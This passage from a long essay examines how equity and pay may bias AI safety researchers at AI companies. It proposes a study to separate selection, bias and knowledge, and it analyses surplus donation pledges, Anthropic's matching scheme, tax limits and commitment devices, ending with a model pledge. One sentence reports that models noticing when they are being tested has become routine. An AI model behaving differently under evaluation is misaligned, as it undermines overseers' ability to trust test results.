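One is selection, since people who are less worried may be more willing to join, and the most worried employees may be more likely to leave. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports a 2024 estimate by Kokotajlo, a former insider, that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had focused on long-term risks had left within several months. This is one person's estimate, but some of the departures are well documented. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) describes several, including that of Jan Leike, who had helped to lead OpenAI's work on controlling very advanced AI and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

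Departures like these can change a team's average opinion even if nobody changes their mind. Imagine 100 safety researchers, half of whom put the risk at 20% and half at 4%, for an average of 12%. If 40 of the more worried people leave, the average among the remaining 60 falls to about 6.7%. An outsider might think the company had made its staff complacent, even though the departures caused the entire drop.

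Another explanation, and the one that worries critics, is that the job biases the people who do it. Their equity, their colleagues or the habit of defending the company may have lowered their estimates.

The third explanation is inside knowledge. Employees may have lower estimates because they have watched a safeguard work, or because they know about research that the company hasn't published. This is also an effect of the job, but it makes their judgement better. It could equally make them more worried. Coxon said that models noticing when someone is testing them had become a daily fact of working with these systems. If an employee had seen this and also owned a lot of equity, the two effects might cancel out and leave their estimate unchanged.

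A single researcher might join a company because she is fairly optimistic, become more optimistic because of what she sees there, and become more optimistic still because her shares are rising. She would probably attribute all of her increased optimism to what she has seen.

### A study that could separate them

To measure selection, researchers would have to record people's views before they have any prospect of a job. They would also have to compare people who got a job with similar people who didn't, to measure the effect of the job itself. The best available comparison is probably between applicants a company hired and those it narrowly rejected. If the company ranks its finalists and has 20 places, the people ranked 18th and 23rd are likely to be much alike. The comparison would be better still if the company drew lots between candidates it considered equally good.

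A university could run the study and keep the answers from the employers, so that applicants would have no reason to flatter them. It would ask people for their estimates before they applied and again a year after the decisions. With invented numbers, the average estimates of catastrophe might look like this:

| Group | Before applying | A year after the decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Hired | 14% | 9% |
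| Narrowly rejected | 14% | 12% |
| Never applied | 20% | 18% |

After a year, employees' risk estimates are nine percentage points below those of people who never applied. Six of those points reflect selection, because they existed before anyone was hired. Over the year, estimates fell by five points among people who got jobs and by two points among both rejected applicants and people who never applied, presumably because of public news. The job therefore accounts for the remaining three points of the gap.

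Those three points could still reflect bias, knowledge or both. Employees learn little about OpenAI's safety plans from access to Anthropic's models, so to help separate bias from knowledge, both groups could grade the same public documents from each company with the names removed, then again with the names restored. If employees became more generous to their own company only when they could see its name, and the rejected applicants did not, loyalty or money would be a better explanation than knowledge. The study could also ask for forecasts of events within the year, such as whether each company will publish a promised safety report. Useful knowledge should make people's forecasts more accurate, while bias should make them err in their employer's favour.

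Separating the effect of equity from the effects of colleagues and status would be harder. A company would have to assign some new employees to all-cash pay at random, because those who chose it would differ from the others from the start. Another comparison is with the researchers whom METR places inside AI companies, who see some of the same evidence as employees but don't own shares. If their views moved as far as the employees' views did, equity would be a less likely cause. However, they also work alongside the company's staff, so colleagues could influence both groups.

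Comparing hired applicants with rejected ones could mislead, because rejection might make people resent the company and grade it more harshly, which would look like a bias among those it hired. People who never applied would provide a partial check, since the company never rejected them. Some rejected applicants would also take jobs at rival AI companies, which would shrink the difference between the groups. And because both hired and rejected applicants had hoped for a job, the comparison could not detect any bias that hoping for a job had already produced in both groups. To detect it, the university would have to start asking people for their views a year or two before they applied, perhaps as students.

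The biggest obstacle is probably recruiting enough people. A simple random comparison needs about 250 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a quarter of a standard deviation, roughly the size of the debaters' bias. About 130 per group would be enough if people's earlier answers predicted their later ones with a correlation of 0.7. A comparison of near misses needs more, because only candidates close to the cut-off are informative. One company's safety team is unlikely to hire that many people in a year, so several companies would have to take part for several years, and each would risk learning that working there makes its safety researchers less reliable.

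## Does giving away the extra pay remove the bias?

A researcher with an offer from an AI company can't wait for a study like that. But she can try to remove one source of bias herself by making a surplus pledge, as Jay Bailey did before he had any offer. She promises to give away her surplus pay:

Surplus = (company pay − tax on company pay) − (baseline pay − tax on baseline pay)

Suppose her baseline is $180,000 and the company offers $400,000 in cash plus equity worth $500,000 a year, a much larger grant than in the earlier examples. Ignoring tax, her surplus is $400,000 + $500,000 − $180,000 = $720,000 a year. She gives that away and lives on $180,000, as she would have in the other job.

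The formula subtracts tax because she can't give away money that she owes the government. With a flat 40% tax and no relief for donations, she would keep $540,000 of the company's $900,000 and $108,000 of the baseline. Her surplus would be $432,000, and she could not keep a promise to donate $720,000. If she could deduct every donation from her taxable income, she could donate the full $720,000 and still have $108,000 to live on. The examples below ignore tax again.

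### What is an extra dollar worth to her?

Donors more often promise a fixed share of their income. That may do a lot of good, but it leaves much of the financial incentive in place:

| Promise | Gives away | Keeps | Gain over the baseline job | Keeps from each extra $1 of pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $900,000 | $720,000 | $1.00 |
| 10% of pay | $90,000 | $810,000 | $630,000 | $0.90 |
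| 50% of pay | $450,000 | $450,000 | $270,000 | $0.50 |
| Surplus pledge | $720,000 | $180,000 | $0 | $0 |

The gain over the baseline job could bias her decision to join. The share of each extra dollar she keeps could later bias her judgment of a release that affects the share price. If her equity rose in value by a tenth, she would be $45,000 richer under a 10% pledge, $25,000 richer under a 50% pledge, and no richer under a surplus pledge.

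The Anthropic employee who defended his equity has pledged half of it to charity and expects to give away most of the rest, though he had not yet been able to sell any when he wrote. Because he has not promised the other half, he still has a personal interest in what it is worth.

The surplus pledge has a gap too, because it protects her only while she earns more than the baseline. If the company dismissed her and the other job was no longer available, she could lose some of the $180,000 she lives on, so she would still have some reason to avoid annoying her managers.

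### The charity's interest in the company

A surplus pledge takes away her reason to want money for herself, but she still has a reason to want the company to do well, because her charity now gains when the share price rises. If the shares fell by a tenth, the charity would receive $50,000 less that year.

If a researcher pledges her shares to charity, her remaining interest in the share price depends on how much she cares about the charity. If she values a dollar given to it as much as 30 cents of her own spending, the pledge reduces that interest by 70%. If she values it as much as a dollar of her own spending, the pledge doesn't reduce that interest at all. Many safety researchers took up the work out of concern for other people, so some may be close to the second case.

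Anthropic increases the charity's stake in the company by adding its own shares to employees' donations. Canelakes reports that about half of the staff take part. The company gives three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees, and one for each one pledged by newer employees. Under the plan quoted in Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*, the 1-for-1 rate applies to anyone whose offer letter is dated 17 May 2024 or later. The company contributes non-voting shares once the employee has donated vested ones.

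Anthropic also caps the match. Its job advertisements in 2022 offered a 3-for-1 match on up to half of an employee's equity grant, and its careers page later offered a 1-for-1 match on up to a quarter. Staff who joined and pledged under the old terms seem to have kept them. These figures come from recruitment pages, which may leave out conditions in the plan itself.

In the example, the researcher donates all $500,000 of her yearly equity, and the company matches the part under the cap:

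| | No match | 1-for-1 on a quarter | 3-for-1 on half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her surplus | $720,000 | $720,000 | $720,000 |
| Anthropic's match | $0 | $125,000 | $750,000 |
| Total for charity each year | $720,000 | $845,000 | $1,470,000 |
| Charity's loss if the shares fall 10% | $50,000 | $62,500 | $125,000 |

Under the older terms, her charity gets $2.50 for each extra dollar of equity. If she values a dollar for the charity at more than 40 cents of her own spending, she has a stronger reason to want a high share price than a selfish colleague who keeps an identical grant. Under the newer terms, the charity gets $1.25 for each extra dollar, so that threshold rises to 80 cents.

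The match also makes it harder to resign. Suppose the researcher's grant vests over four years and she wants to leave after one because she no longer trusts the company. If her pay and the share price stayed the same, moving to the baseline job would cost someone with no pledge $2.16 million over the remaining three years. If she had pledged her surplus and had the 3-for-1 match, she would lose nothing herself, but her charity would lose $4.41 million. A generous person might find that harder to accept than a loss of her own, and she could stay without feeling greedy.

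Pledging shares to charity also gives employees a little power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its listing, describes Class E shares for employees other than the founders, which carry votes on a few matters but no right to any money. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's newsletter commentary on the prospectus, says that employees' Class E votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares they have pledged. It also concludes that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust that elects most of the board. An employee who pledges more therefore gets more say in how Anthropic is run. She may value that influence for good reasons, but she gets it only by working there.

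### Does one person's pledge change much?

The Anthropic employee replied to this worry that his colleagues' donations already gave him a charitable reason to want the company to succeed. He estimated that he would have 99% of that incentive even without his own shares.

The sums support him. Canelakes cites a TechCrunch estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock, which would bring in roughly $53 billion of matching shares at a price of $95. Protos reports that Anthropic has already recorded a $2 billion expense to match the shares that employees donated in August 2026 alone.

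If the share price fell by a tenth, charities would lose about $7.6 billion of the $76 billion total. Suppose the researcher in the example thinks only 1% of that money will go to causes as good as her own. Those causes would lose $76 million, about 600 times the $125,000 that her charity would lose through her own shares and their match. If she cares about causes in proportion to the money they receive, her own donations hardly change what she wants for the company.

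Few people are so impartial about money. A donor may care far more about a clinic she pays for herself than about a hundred clinics her colleagues pay for, and the pledge would then give her a new interest in the share price. The employee may be an exception, but the only evidence is his own account of his motives.

If his argument is right, neither pledging the surplus nor refusing equity would remove the charitable reason to want Anthropic to succeed. People who have never worked there would have the same reason if they cared about the same causes. The pledge would still stop the researcher from wanting Anthropic to succeed for the sake of a bigger house or an early retirement, a motive his argument doesn't address.

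### Who should receive the money?

AI safety is the obvious cause for a safety researcher to donate to, because she knows the field and can tell a good project from a bad one better than most donors can. But a participant in an online discussion about pledges for company staff objected that her donations could compound her own mistake. If she has misjudged what makes AI safer, her job does harm and her donations pay other people to do more of it.

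One example from the discussion was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Safety researchers helped develop it to make models do what people want, but it also helped turn language models into popular products. A critic thought it had greatly sped up the race between companies. Another participant replied that any useful alignment technique will also make models more capable, so a researcher who avoids all such work will achieve nothing. Someone who sides with the critic would expect many safety donations to backfire, and a promise to give to "safety causes" wouldn't prevent that.

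The objector suggested choosing recipients that specifically hedge against the harm the donor might be doing. A researcher who believes in working from inside could, for instance, fund a group that campaigns for the companies to stop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gift to safety research like her own does 5 units of good if her approach is right and 5 units of harm if it is wrong. A gift to the campaigners does 1 unit of harm if her approach is right and 5 units of good if it is wrong. The best choice depends on how confident she is:

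| Chance that her approach is right | Expected value of the safety gift | Expected value of the campaign gift |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | +2 |
| 62.5% | +1.25 | +1.25 |
| 80% | +3 | +0.2 |

A researcher who is 80% confident would fund more safety research. But her job may have inflated her confidence, and if an unbiased estimate were 55%, funding the campaigners would be the better choice. The example favours hedging only because the campaign does little harm if she is right. A campaign that drove careful researchers out of the companies might do much more harm.

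Donating to an unrelated cause, such as malaria prevention, avoids this problem because the donations do good even if she is wrong about AI or the job. But she would still want the company to make money for the charity's sake, especially if she cares deeply about its work.

One participant in the discussion wanted to remove that motive as well. He argued that people who give to organisations they believe in have a reason to keep earning and to do whatever the company asks. He thought a pledge would make internal pressure much easier to resist only if researchers promised to "burn" nearly everything above about $100,000 a year, meaning give it to a random, ineffective charity. Donors who don't care what a charity does have no reason to earn more for it.

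Burning the extra pay is the most complete way to remove the incentive, but it is very expensive. If another charity could save a life for $5,000, burning $720,000 a year would mean saving 144 fewer lives a year. That might be worth it for someone whose verdict could decide whether a dangerous model is released, if wanting to give more to charity were likely to change the verdict. It would clearly not be worth it for a junior researcher whose reports rarely affect the share price. It would also achieve little for anyone like the Anthropic employee, because his colleagues would go on giving to the causes he cares about.

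For most researchers, giving to a cause unrelated to AI seems a better default than giving to AI safety or to a charity they consider useless. It removes the personal gain and doesn't compound any mistake they have made about AI, and the money still helps someone. A researcher who notices that she is watching the share price because the charity would benefit could switch to a cause she finds worthy but unexciting.

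Anthropic's match also gives employees a reason to favor charities over political causes, because it doesn't cover political donations. The employee who pledged half of his equity now thinks the pledge may have been a mistake, because political donations might do more good even without the match and the tax advantages. A researcher who wanted to fund a campaign for stricter laws might likewise choose a less useful recipient because the company would match the gift.

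### Can donations make up for harm?

Some people want company staff to donate for a different reason, to compensate for the harm their work may do. In the same discussion, one participant proposed that employees give a percentage of their pay to AI safety to offset their contribution to capabilities. He compared this to carbon offsets and to the taxes and licences that governments impose on polluters.

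One participant wondered what percentage of pay would be enough. Another guessed about 100% on average, with wide variation. The reasoning was that a unit of safety work does perhaps 20 times as much good as a unit of capabilities work does harm, but money buys safety work so inefficiently that most of this advantage disappears.

The proposer thought 10% might be reasonable if everyone gave it. He believed that spending on capabilities exceeds spending on safety by about 1,000 to 1, and that a universal 10% pledge could bring the ratio down to 10 to 1. This would work only if companies spent almost all their money on staff, and they don't. Anthropic spent $1.711 billion on staff in one quarter of 2026, a tenth of which is $171 million. It also spent more than $7.3 billion on computing in the first half of the year, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi, or an average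 of more than $3.6 billion a quarter. The donations would be less than one-thirtieth of the combined spending. This estimate is rough because some of the computing serves customers and some of the staff already work on safety.

Several participants rejected offsetting altogether. One asked what would happen if the law allowed people to offset a murder. Another said that nothing can offset creating something that ends the world. These objections are strong if a researcher's work adds noticeably to the chance of human extinction, because no donation could compensate the people who died. They are weaker for smaller or more reversible harms. The proposer also doubted that capabilities work should be compared with murder.

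Offsetting is also a poor protection against bias. A researcher who gives 10% still keeps 90 cents of every extra dollar, so she has nearly as much reason as before to think well of the company. She also has to estimate how much harm her work does before she can decide how much to give. That harm is very hard to estimate, and the lower her estimate, the more she keeps. Under a surplus pledge, she owes the same amount however harmful she thinks her work is.

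### Do people cheat more easily for a good cause?

Giving the money away could make bias worse if people relax their standards when someone else benefits. *Cheating More When the Spoils Are Split* (Wiltermuth, 2011) found in four experiments that people were more likely to overstate their performance on a task when they shared the reward with another person, even an anonymous stranger, than when they kept it all. In three of the experiments, sharing the reward also made participants see the overstatement as less unethical.

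*Self-Serving Altruism?* (Gino, Ayal and Ariely, 2013) similarly reported that participants cheated more when more people stood to benefit. Journals have since retracted several other papers that Gino co-wrote, so this study deserves little weight on its own.

Both papers are about cheating, which people usually know they are doing, unlike motivated reasoning. The cheaters also kept part of the reward, so they are more like a researcher who has pledged half of her pay than one who has pledged all of her extra pay. The results fit Kunda's theory that people need a justification for the conclusion they want. "The money will save lives" is a strong justification, but a researcher who keeps none of the money has less to justify.

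The advisers in Moore and colleagues' experiment who received a fixed fee were still biased, which is better evidence that people can be biased without any personal gain. A researcher who sees herself as working on behalf of her charity might favour Anthropic in the same way, though nobody in that experiment was working for a charity.

### Do good deeds excuse later lapses?

Another worry is moral licensing, in which people who have done something good feel free to behave worse afterwards. A researcher who gives away $720,000 a year might feel she has proved her integrity and needn't risk an argument over a safety report.

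Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg (2015) combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing*. On average, people who had first done or thought about something good behaved worse than a control group by 0.31 standard deviations, a fairly small effect. Published studies found larger effects than unpublished ones, which suggests that journals favoured positive results.

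Kuper and Bott (2019) tested this suspicion in *Has the Evidence for Moral Licensing Been Inflated by Publication Bias?*, using two statistical methods to estimate the effect with the missing studies included. One method gave 0.18 standard deviations. The other gave −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero, though Kuper and Bott thought it might be too low. The true effect is therefore probably small and may not exist.

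Laboratory studies of moral licensing typically involve a minor good deed and a choice soon afterwards, so they are only a rough guide to how someone who gives away most of her income for years will behave. Living on far less than her colleagues might remind her every month why she made the pledge, or it might make her feel superior to them and stop questioning herself. Moral licensing is a reason for her to keep asking others to check her work after she pledges, but the evidence is too weak to be a reason not to pledge.

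### What does the pledge leave untouched?

Even a perfect surplus pledge would leave her with the other benefits of the job: a prestigious employer, colleagues whose respect she wants, early access to the most advanced models and a chance to influence the company. Her friends might admire her more for giving so much away, and they would admire a $720,000 donation from an Anthropic salary more than a modest one from a university salary. If the Anthropic employee is right that surroundings distort judgement much more than equity does, the pledge addresses the smaller source of bias.

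Pledging the extra pay can also create a new argument for taking the job. Before the pledge, the money was a selfish reason that she might have distrusted. Afterwards, she can tell herself that accepting the offer would bring charity up to $1.47 million a year. That may be true, and even a good reason to accept, but it can easily hide a weak case for the work itself. Suppose she thinks her research at the company would do slight harm, but her donations would do enough good to outweigh it. She would then be taking the job to raise money rather than to work on safety, and she could probably raise money at a less dangerous business.

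Bailey meant his version of the pledge to change how the job looked to him before he chose it. For that purpose, a researcher should ignore the donations at first. She can ask whether she would take the job if it paid exactly her baseline and nobody received the rest. If she wouldn't, she should be suspicious of any later calculation in which the charity's gain changes her answer.

Bailey limits the pledge to AI companies and similar cases because the incentive to earn more is usually useful. A surgeon who gave away everything above a threshold would have no financial reason to take on more operations, and her patients might be worse off. At an AI company, the same incentive could lead a researcher to help build something she would otherwise oppose. The pledge makes sense when she can't rule that out, and she loses less by giving up the incentive when she is less sure that the company does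 good.

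## How should a pledge to give be written so that it holds?

A surplus pledge protects a researcher only if she keeps it, and she will be most tempted to break it once the money arrives. The largest pledges in the industry would be easy to break. Anthropic's seven founders have each promised 80% of their equity to charity, about $112 billion in total at the listing price. But the company's prospectus calls these promises "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, as Canelakes reports. The amounts, dates and recipients are still undecided.

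This wording means that nobody can force the founders to give. It isn't evidence that they plan to back out, because a company selling shares has good reason to warn investors about anything that might not happen. The historian Benjamin Soskis, quoted in KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, thinks few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

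Founders who keep their promise will still have a large financial interest in the company. Lake (2026), in *British-born Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark is a multi-billionaire*, cites a valuation of $23.1 billion for Clark's stake after the first day of trading. Giving away 80% would leave him about $4.6 billion, and a 10% fall in the share price would still cost him $460 million. Founders would also keep voting power. According to Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, a founder could give away 98% of his shares and still help decide how the founders' controlling vote is used.

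Giving What We Can, a charity founded in Oxford in 2009, runs a much older pledge, whose signers promise to give at least 10% of their income for life. Infobae's *Estudiantes prometieron en 2009 donar el 10% de sueldo* (2026) counts almost 11,500 signers, at least 50 of them current or former Anthropic employees. The number who still give may be much lower. The pledge isn't legally binding either, as Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* points out.

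### Should the promise be binding?

*The Pledging Puzzle* (Andreoni and Serra-Garcia, 2021) studied promises to give that donors could take back. In the experiment, thanking people who had chosen to pledge made them less likely to back out. So a revocable promise has some value, and small social rewards can help people keep it. But the participants were giving up far less than a researcher with a large share grant would.

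The Anthropic employee who defended holding equity says his pledge to give away half of it is legally binding. He had considered irrevocably pledging all of it, or never taking possession of it, mainly to show outsiders that at least one employee didn't have this bias.

A donor can also give immediately instead of pledging. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who invested early in Anthropic, moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally, according to a spokesperson quoted by KSL. An employee can't do this with shares that haven't vested.

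A binding pledge is risky for a researcher, because she might fall ill or have a child who needs expensive care. A reasonable compromise is to make the pledge of her equity as binding as the company's rules allow, and to cover her salary with a less binding promise that other people check. Her equity is the most likely source of a sudden gain, and she doesn't need it to pay the rent.

### When should she make it?

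She should promise before she has an offer, as Bailey did. Once she knows what the job pays, she can work out how much each choice of wording would cost her, and she could persuade herself that a slightly higher baseline is only realistic.

People also find it easier to be generous with money they don't have yet. In *Give More Tomorrow* (2011), Breman tested this with a Swedish charity's monthly donors, asking some to increase their gift immediately and others to commit to an increase that would start later. The second group agreed to larger increases on average. But a researcher who pledges easily because the payment is far off may find it harder than she expected to give the money up when her shares vest, which is a reason to make the pledge hard to undo.

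If a researcher already has an offer, a pledge can still remove much of the incentive that could bias her later judgements. It can't undo any bias the offer has already caused, so she should have someone else set the baseline.

### Which baseline?

The baseline can matter more than any other part of the pledge. A job at METR pays about $255,000 a year more than one at the UK AI Security Institute. If a researcher would have gone to the institute but names METR as her alternative, she keeps that difference, before tax, without breaking the pledge. She should use as her baseline a job she has been offered or could very probably get, and keep a copy of the offer or advertisement.

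A simpler method is to keep a fixed sum and give away the rest. Toby Ord, a founder of Giving What We Can, promised to give away everything he earned above £20,000 a year, according to Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026). He expected this to come to about £1 million over his career. Anyone with his payslips could check whether he had kept his word, because the promise doesn't depend on what he might have earned elsewhere. However, a researcher with children in San Francisco would find £20,000 very hard to live on, and she is unlikely to keep a promise that makes her miserable.

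The baseline also needs a rule for increases. If it starts at $180,000 and rises with inflation of 3% a year, it will be about $209,000 after five years. If she instead raises it by 10% a year, because she is sure she would have been promoted in the other job, it will be about $290,000. By then she is keeping $81,000 a year more, though each increase may have seemed fair. If the pledge ties the baseline to a published price index, she doesn't have to decide what increase is fair.

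A researcher could avoid some of these problems by asking the company to pay her less. In *Voluntary Salary Reduction*, jefftk (2025) describes doing this at a nonprofit. He began with a cut of $15,000 a year, raised it to $135,000 seven months later, and ended it in March 2026 because he wanted more choice about where to give. A pay cut would spare her taxes and paperwork, but an AI company would keep the money. The cut might also be easy to reverse at the next pay review.

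### When does equity count?

A researcher's pledge could apply to her equity when the company grants it, when it vests or when she sells it. Applying it at sale is the worst choice, because she decides when to sell. She could hold the shares for 20 years while their value rises and owe nothing in that time.

A pledge works better if it applies from the day of the grant and covers a number of shares instead of a sum of money. The grant in the earlier examples was 6,020 shares, worth $500,000 at $83 each. If the researcher pledges $500,000 and the price rises to $126, she keeps about $259,000, so she still has a personal reason to want a high share price. If the price falls to $66.40, she owes $500,000 for shares worth $400,000. If she pledges the shares themselves, she neither gains nor loses when the price changes.

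An employee can't hand over her shares until they vest, and a lock-up may delay her further. Before Anthropic's listing, Manifold Markets' *Proposal Anthropic equity swap* suggested a way around a similar problem. An outside donor would give cash to an employee's charity immediately in exchange for her financial interest in some shares, then wait until the shares could be sold. But employees' contracts generally prevented them from selling equity or even borrowing against it, according to an online post by someone who advises donors.

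The pledge should therefore require the transfer within a fixed period after the rules first permit it. Thirty days is enough for the paperwork and leaves little time to wait for a better price.

### What does a donor-advised fund settle?

She will often transfer the shares to a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which she can later recommend grants. Anthropic works with companies that provide these accounts. Once the shares are in the fund, she can't take them back or spend them on herself, so the effect on her own finances is the same as if she had given them to a hospital.

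A donor to the fund can decide later which working charity gets the money, and when. Canelakes notes that such funds have no annual payout requirement, so a donor could leave the money there for decades. David Callahan, who edits a publication about philanthropy, told Transformer that many very rich people give little in the early years because they are busy, though he expects Anthropic's staff to follow through eventually. Adam Nash is more optimistic. He told KSL that people working in AI are already giving, though his company, Daffy, runs donor-advised funds and benefits when they do.

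Employees can also promise shares to a fund without having delivered them yet. In early 2026, the donation adviser mentioned above guessed that about 99% of the Anthropic equity intended for employees' funds was pledged but not yet delivered. The adviser called the post's numbers wild guesses, and much may have changed since.

The researcher should ask the fund to sell the company's shares as soon as it can, so that her charitable budget stops depending on their price. A deadline for grants, such as 12 months after the sale, prevents the money from sitting unused. It also limits how long she can enjoy the attention of charities that hope to receive the money.

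### How do tax limits affect the pledge?

The researcher's tax bill depends on how much of her giving she can deduct. In the United States, donors to public charities can generally deduct cash gifts up to 60% of their income for the year and gifts of shares that have grown in value up to 30%. They can carry the excess forward to later years, but someone who gives away most of her income every year may never be able to use it.

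The researcher in the earlier example earns $900,000 and has a baseline of $180,000, with a flat 40% tax. Suppose she sells her shares and promises to give the whole $720,000 in cash. She can deduct only $540,000, so she pays tax on the other $360,000:

Tax = 40% × $360,000 = $144,000

Left to live on = $900,000 − $720,000 − $144,000 = $36,000

The baseline job would have left her $108,000 after tax, so she should give $648,000 to keep the same amount. If her pledge didn't account for the limit, she would be left with a third of the income she had planned on and would probably abandon the pledge within a year. The actual figures are slightly worse for her, because since 2026 donors in the top 37% tax bracket save at most 35 cents for each dollar they deduct.

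British rules are less restrictive for someone in her position. Under Gift Aid, which lets charities reclaim basic-rate tax on cash donations, a donor's gifts in a year must not exceed four times the tax she has paid. A highly paid researcher would rarely reach that limit. Gifts of listed shares qualify for a separate tax relief. Because these rules can change, the pledge should refer to the law in force each year.

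Timing can cause trouble even when the total is manageable. Suppose 1,505 shares vest at $126 each and count as $189,630 of income. At a 40% tax rate, she owes $75,852. If a lock-up prevents her from selling or donating the shares until the following year, she must find that money elsewhere, and she will get the deduction for her gift a year late. By then the shares might be back at $83 and worth $124,915. Employers often hold back some shares to cover the tax, which largely solves the problem. Otherwise, she should keep enough cash to pay the bill and give away any tax she later recovers.

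### Does giving everything away make it harder to quit?

The best argument against a surplus pledge is that savings make people independent. A researcher with two years' expenses in the bank can refuse to approve a dangerous release, resign and look for other work. If she had given everything away, she might keep quiet because she needed next month's salary. A pledge meant to protect her judgement from money could therefore make her more afraid of losing her job.

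A surplus pledge is less risky than it seems in this respect, because she keeps whatever she would have saved in the other job. In the example, she has $108,000 a year after tax, so if she spends $80,000, she can save $28,000. But at that rate she would need more than four years to save $120,000, and the crucial dispute might happen in her first year.

The remedy is to exempt a leaving fund from the pledge. If she spends $80,000 a year and wants to be able to live for 18 months without work, she needs:

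$80,000 × 1.5 = $120,000

Her surplus pay goes into the fund until the fund is full, and after that all her surplus goes to charity. In the example, her cash surplus is $220,000 a year before tax and $132,000 after, so she could fill the fund in about 11 months. A researcher who takes a $425,000 salary at Anthropic when she could have earned $395,000 at METR has a cash surplus of only $18,000 a year after tax. She would need almost seven years to fill the fund that way, so she should use her existing savings or the first shares she sells.

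The fund brings back a little of the incentive she was trying to remove, since she gains by staying until it is full, so it is better to fill it before she starts the job if she can. She should also keep it in cash or something similarly safe, because a serious safety dispute might cause the company's share price to fall just when she needs the money.

People with few savings should be especially careful about pledging. jefftk did not want pay cuts to become a norm at nonprofits, because social pressure might lead junior staff to make unwise financial decisions. The same could happen with pledges if safety researchers began to treat them as a test of sincerity. A new graduate with student debt might reasonably repay it and save enough to be able to leave her job before she gives anything.

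### Who checks, and what happens if she breaks it?

Other people should check the figures because even careful donors can misjudge their own finances. jefftk believed that he and his wife were drawing on their savings to give more. When he did the sums, he found they were $9,000 richer, after inflation, than when he left Google two years earlier, despite donating half their income.

A friend outside the industry and an accountant should check the pledge once a year against the researcher's tax return, payslips, equity statement and donation receipts. Colleagues are poor checkers because most of them own the same shares, and a spouse would benefit from a lenient verdict. It also helps to let people ask about the pledge in public, as Bailey did, but they will rarely have seen the documents.

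The pledge should then carry a penalty for breaking it. In their review *Commitment Devices* (2010), Bryan, Karlan and Nelson distinguish hard commitments, which carry a financial penalty, from soft ones, whose penalty is mainly psychological. Giné, Karlan and Zinman tested a hard commitment on smokers in the Philippines, who could put money into an account and would lose it if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Smokers offered the account were more likely to pass the test than those who weren't, though only a small minority accepted the offer. Smoking is an obvious lapse, but a researcher who reduces her donations may not think she has lapsed, so her pledge needs exact dates and amounts.

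Giving What We Can's main sanction is damage to a member's reputation. It removed the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried from its public list of members after his company collapsed and a court convicted him of fraud, Infobae reports. That protected the organisation's name but came too late to influence his behaviour. For a researcher, a modest automatic penalty would work sooner. For example, if she owes $100,000 and pays more than 60 days late, she could owe another $10,000. Her checkers could also tell a few people whose respect she values that she is late. A much harsher penalty might tempt her to hide a late payment.

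### When may she change it?

A researcher can safely change who receives her pledged money, because the change doesn't affect how much she keeps. Such a change is sensible if, for example, she learns that her chosen charity is ineffective. Giving What We Can's pledge originally covered only poverty in developing countries, but in 2014 the organisation broadened it to improving the lives of others, which allowed members to support animal welfare or work on catastrophic risks.

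Changes that let her keep more money are much more dangerous, particularly after an enormous offer. Suppose she made her pledge expecting $900,000 a year, and a company then offers her $5 million. Ignoring tax, her surplus would be $4.82 million. She could tell herself, truthfully, that she never had such a sum in mind and that giving half would still mean donating $2.41 million, more than three times what she had planned. But accepting would also gain her $2.41 million a year for herself, just when she most needs to judge the offer impartially. The pledge should therefore state that it has no upper limit.

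The pledge needs an exception for real emergencies, which the researcher should define in advance. Both checkers should have to agree before she uses it, and it should not cover shares the company has already granted. She can provide for predictable needs, such as children, by setting an allowance for each dependant when she signs.

Her checkers should look for these signs that the pledge is failing:

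| Problem | What the checkers would notice |
|---|---|
| The baseline creeps up | It rises faster than prices, often just after a pay rise |
| She postpones giving | She can transfer her vested shares, but there are no receipts |
| She owes tax on shares she can't sell | She pays the tax from her living money, then asks to skip a donation |
| Her family needs more money | A one-off exception returns every year |
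| She receives an enormous offer | Her doubts about the pledge begin in the same month |

### A model pledge

This version uses the figures from the example. Someone else would need different sums.

1. I make this promise on 1 March 2027, before any AI company has offered me a job. It applies to every job I take at one.
2. My baseline is $180,000 a year before tax, the salary of the job I would otherwise take. I may add $15,000 for each dependant. These sums rise with consumer prices and for no other reason.
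3. I will give away everything an AI company pays me above my baseline, after tax, with no upper limit. This includes all equity, counted in shares from the day the company grants it.
4. I may first put $120,000 in cash into a leaving fund. I will spend it only if I leave or lose the job, or in a family emergency.
5. I will give my surplus salary every three months. I will transfer shares to a donor-advised fund within 30 days of the first date the rules allow, and ask the fund to sell them at once. Within 12 months of the sale, I will recommend grants of all the money to charities that do not work on AI.
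6. I may keep enough money or shares to pay the tax I owe. If I get any of that tax back, I will give it away.
7. Two people who own no shares in AI companies and do not share my finances will check my tax return, payslips, equity statement and donation receipts every year.
8. If a payment is more than 60 days late, I will add 10% to it, and my checkers will tell the five people I have named to them.
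9. I may change the recipients at any time, as long as they do not work on AI. I may keep more money only because of serious illness, a relative's need for care or a change in the law, and only if both checkers agree. No change will release shares that a company has already granted me.

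## What else can researchers do to protect their own judgement?

A researcher who has pledged to give away her surplus pay still wants her colleagues' respect and spends her days with people who believe in the company. One who can't or won't give the money away has the financial incentive as well. Both can use other safeguards, most of which take little money or effort, though experimenters have tested only some of them.

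### Judging the company before the offer

Before applying, a researcher can write a dated page on what she thinks of the company, why joining might do good and what would change her mind, then send a copy to a friend. In an experiment by Gneezy and colleagues, advisers were less biased when they evaluated investments before learning their commission, but they did not choose the order themselves.

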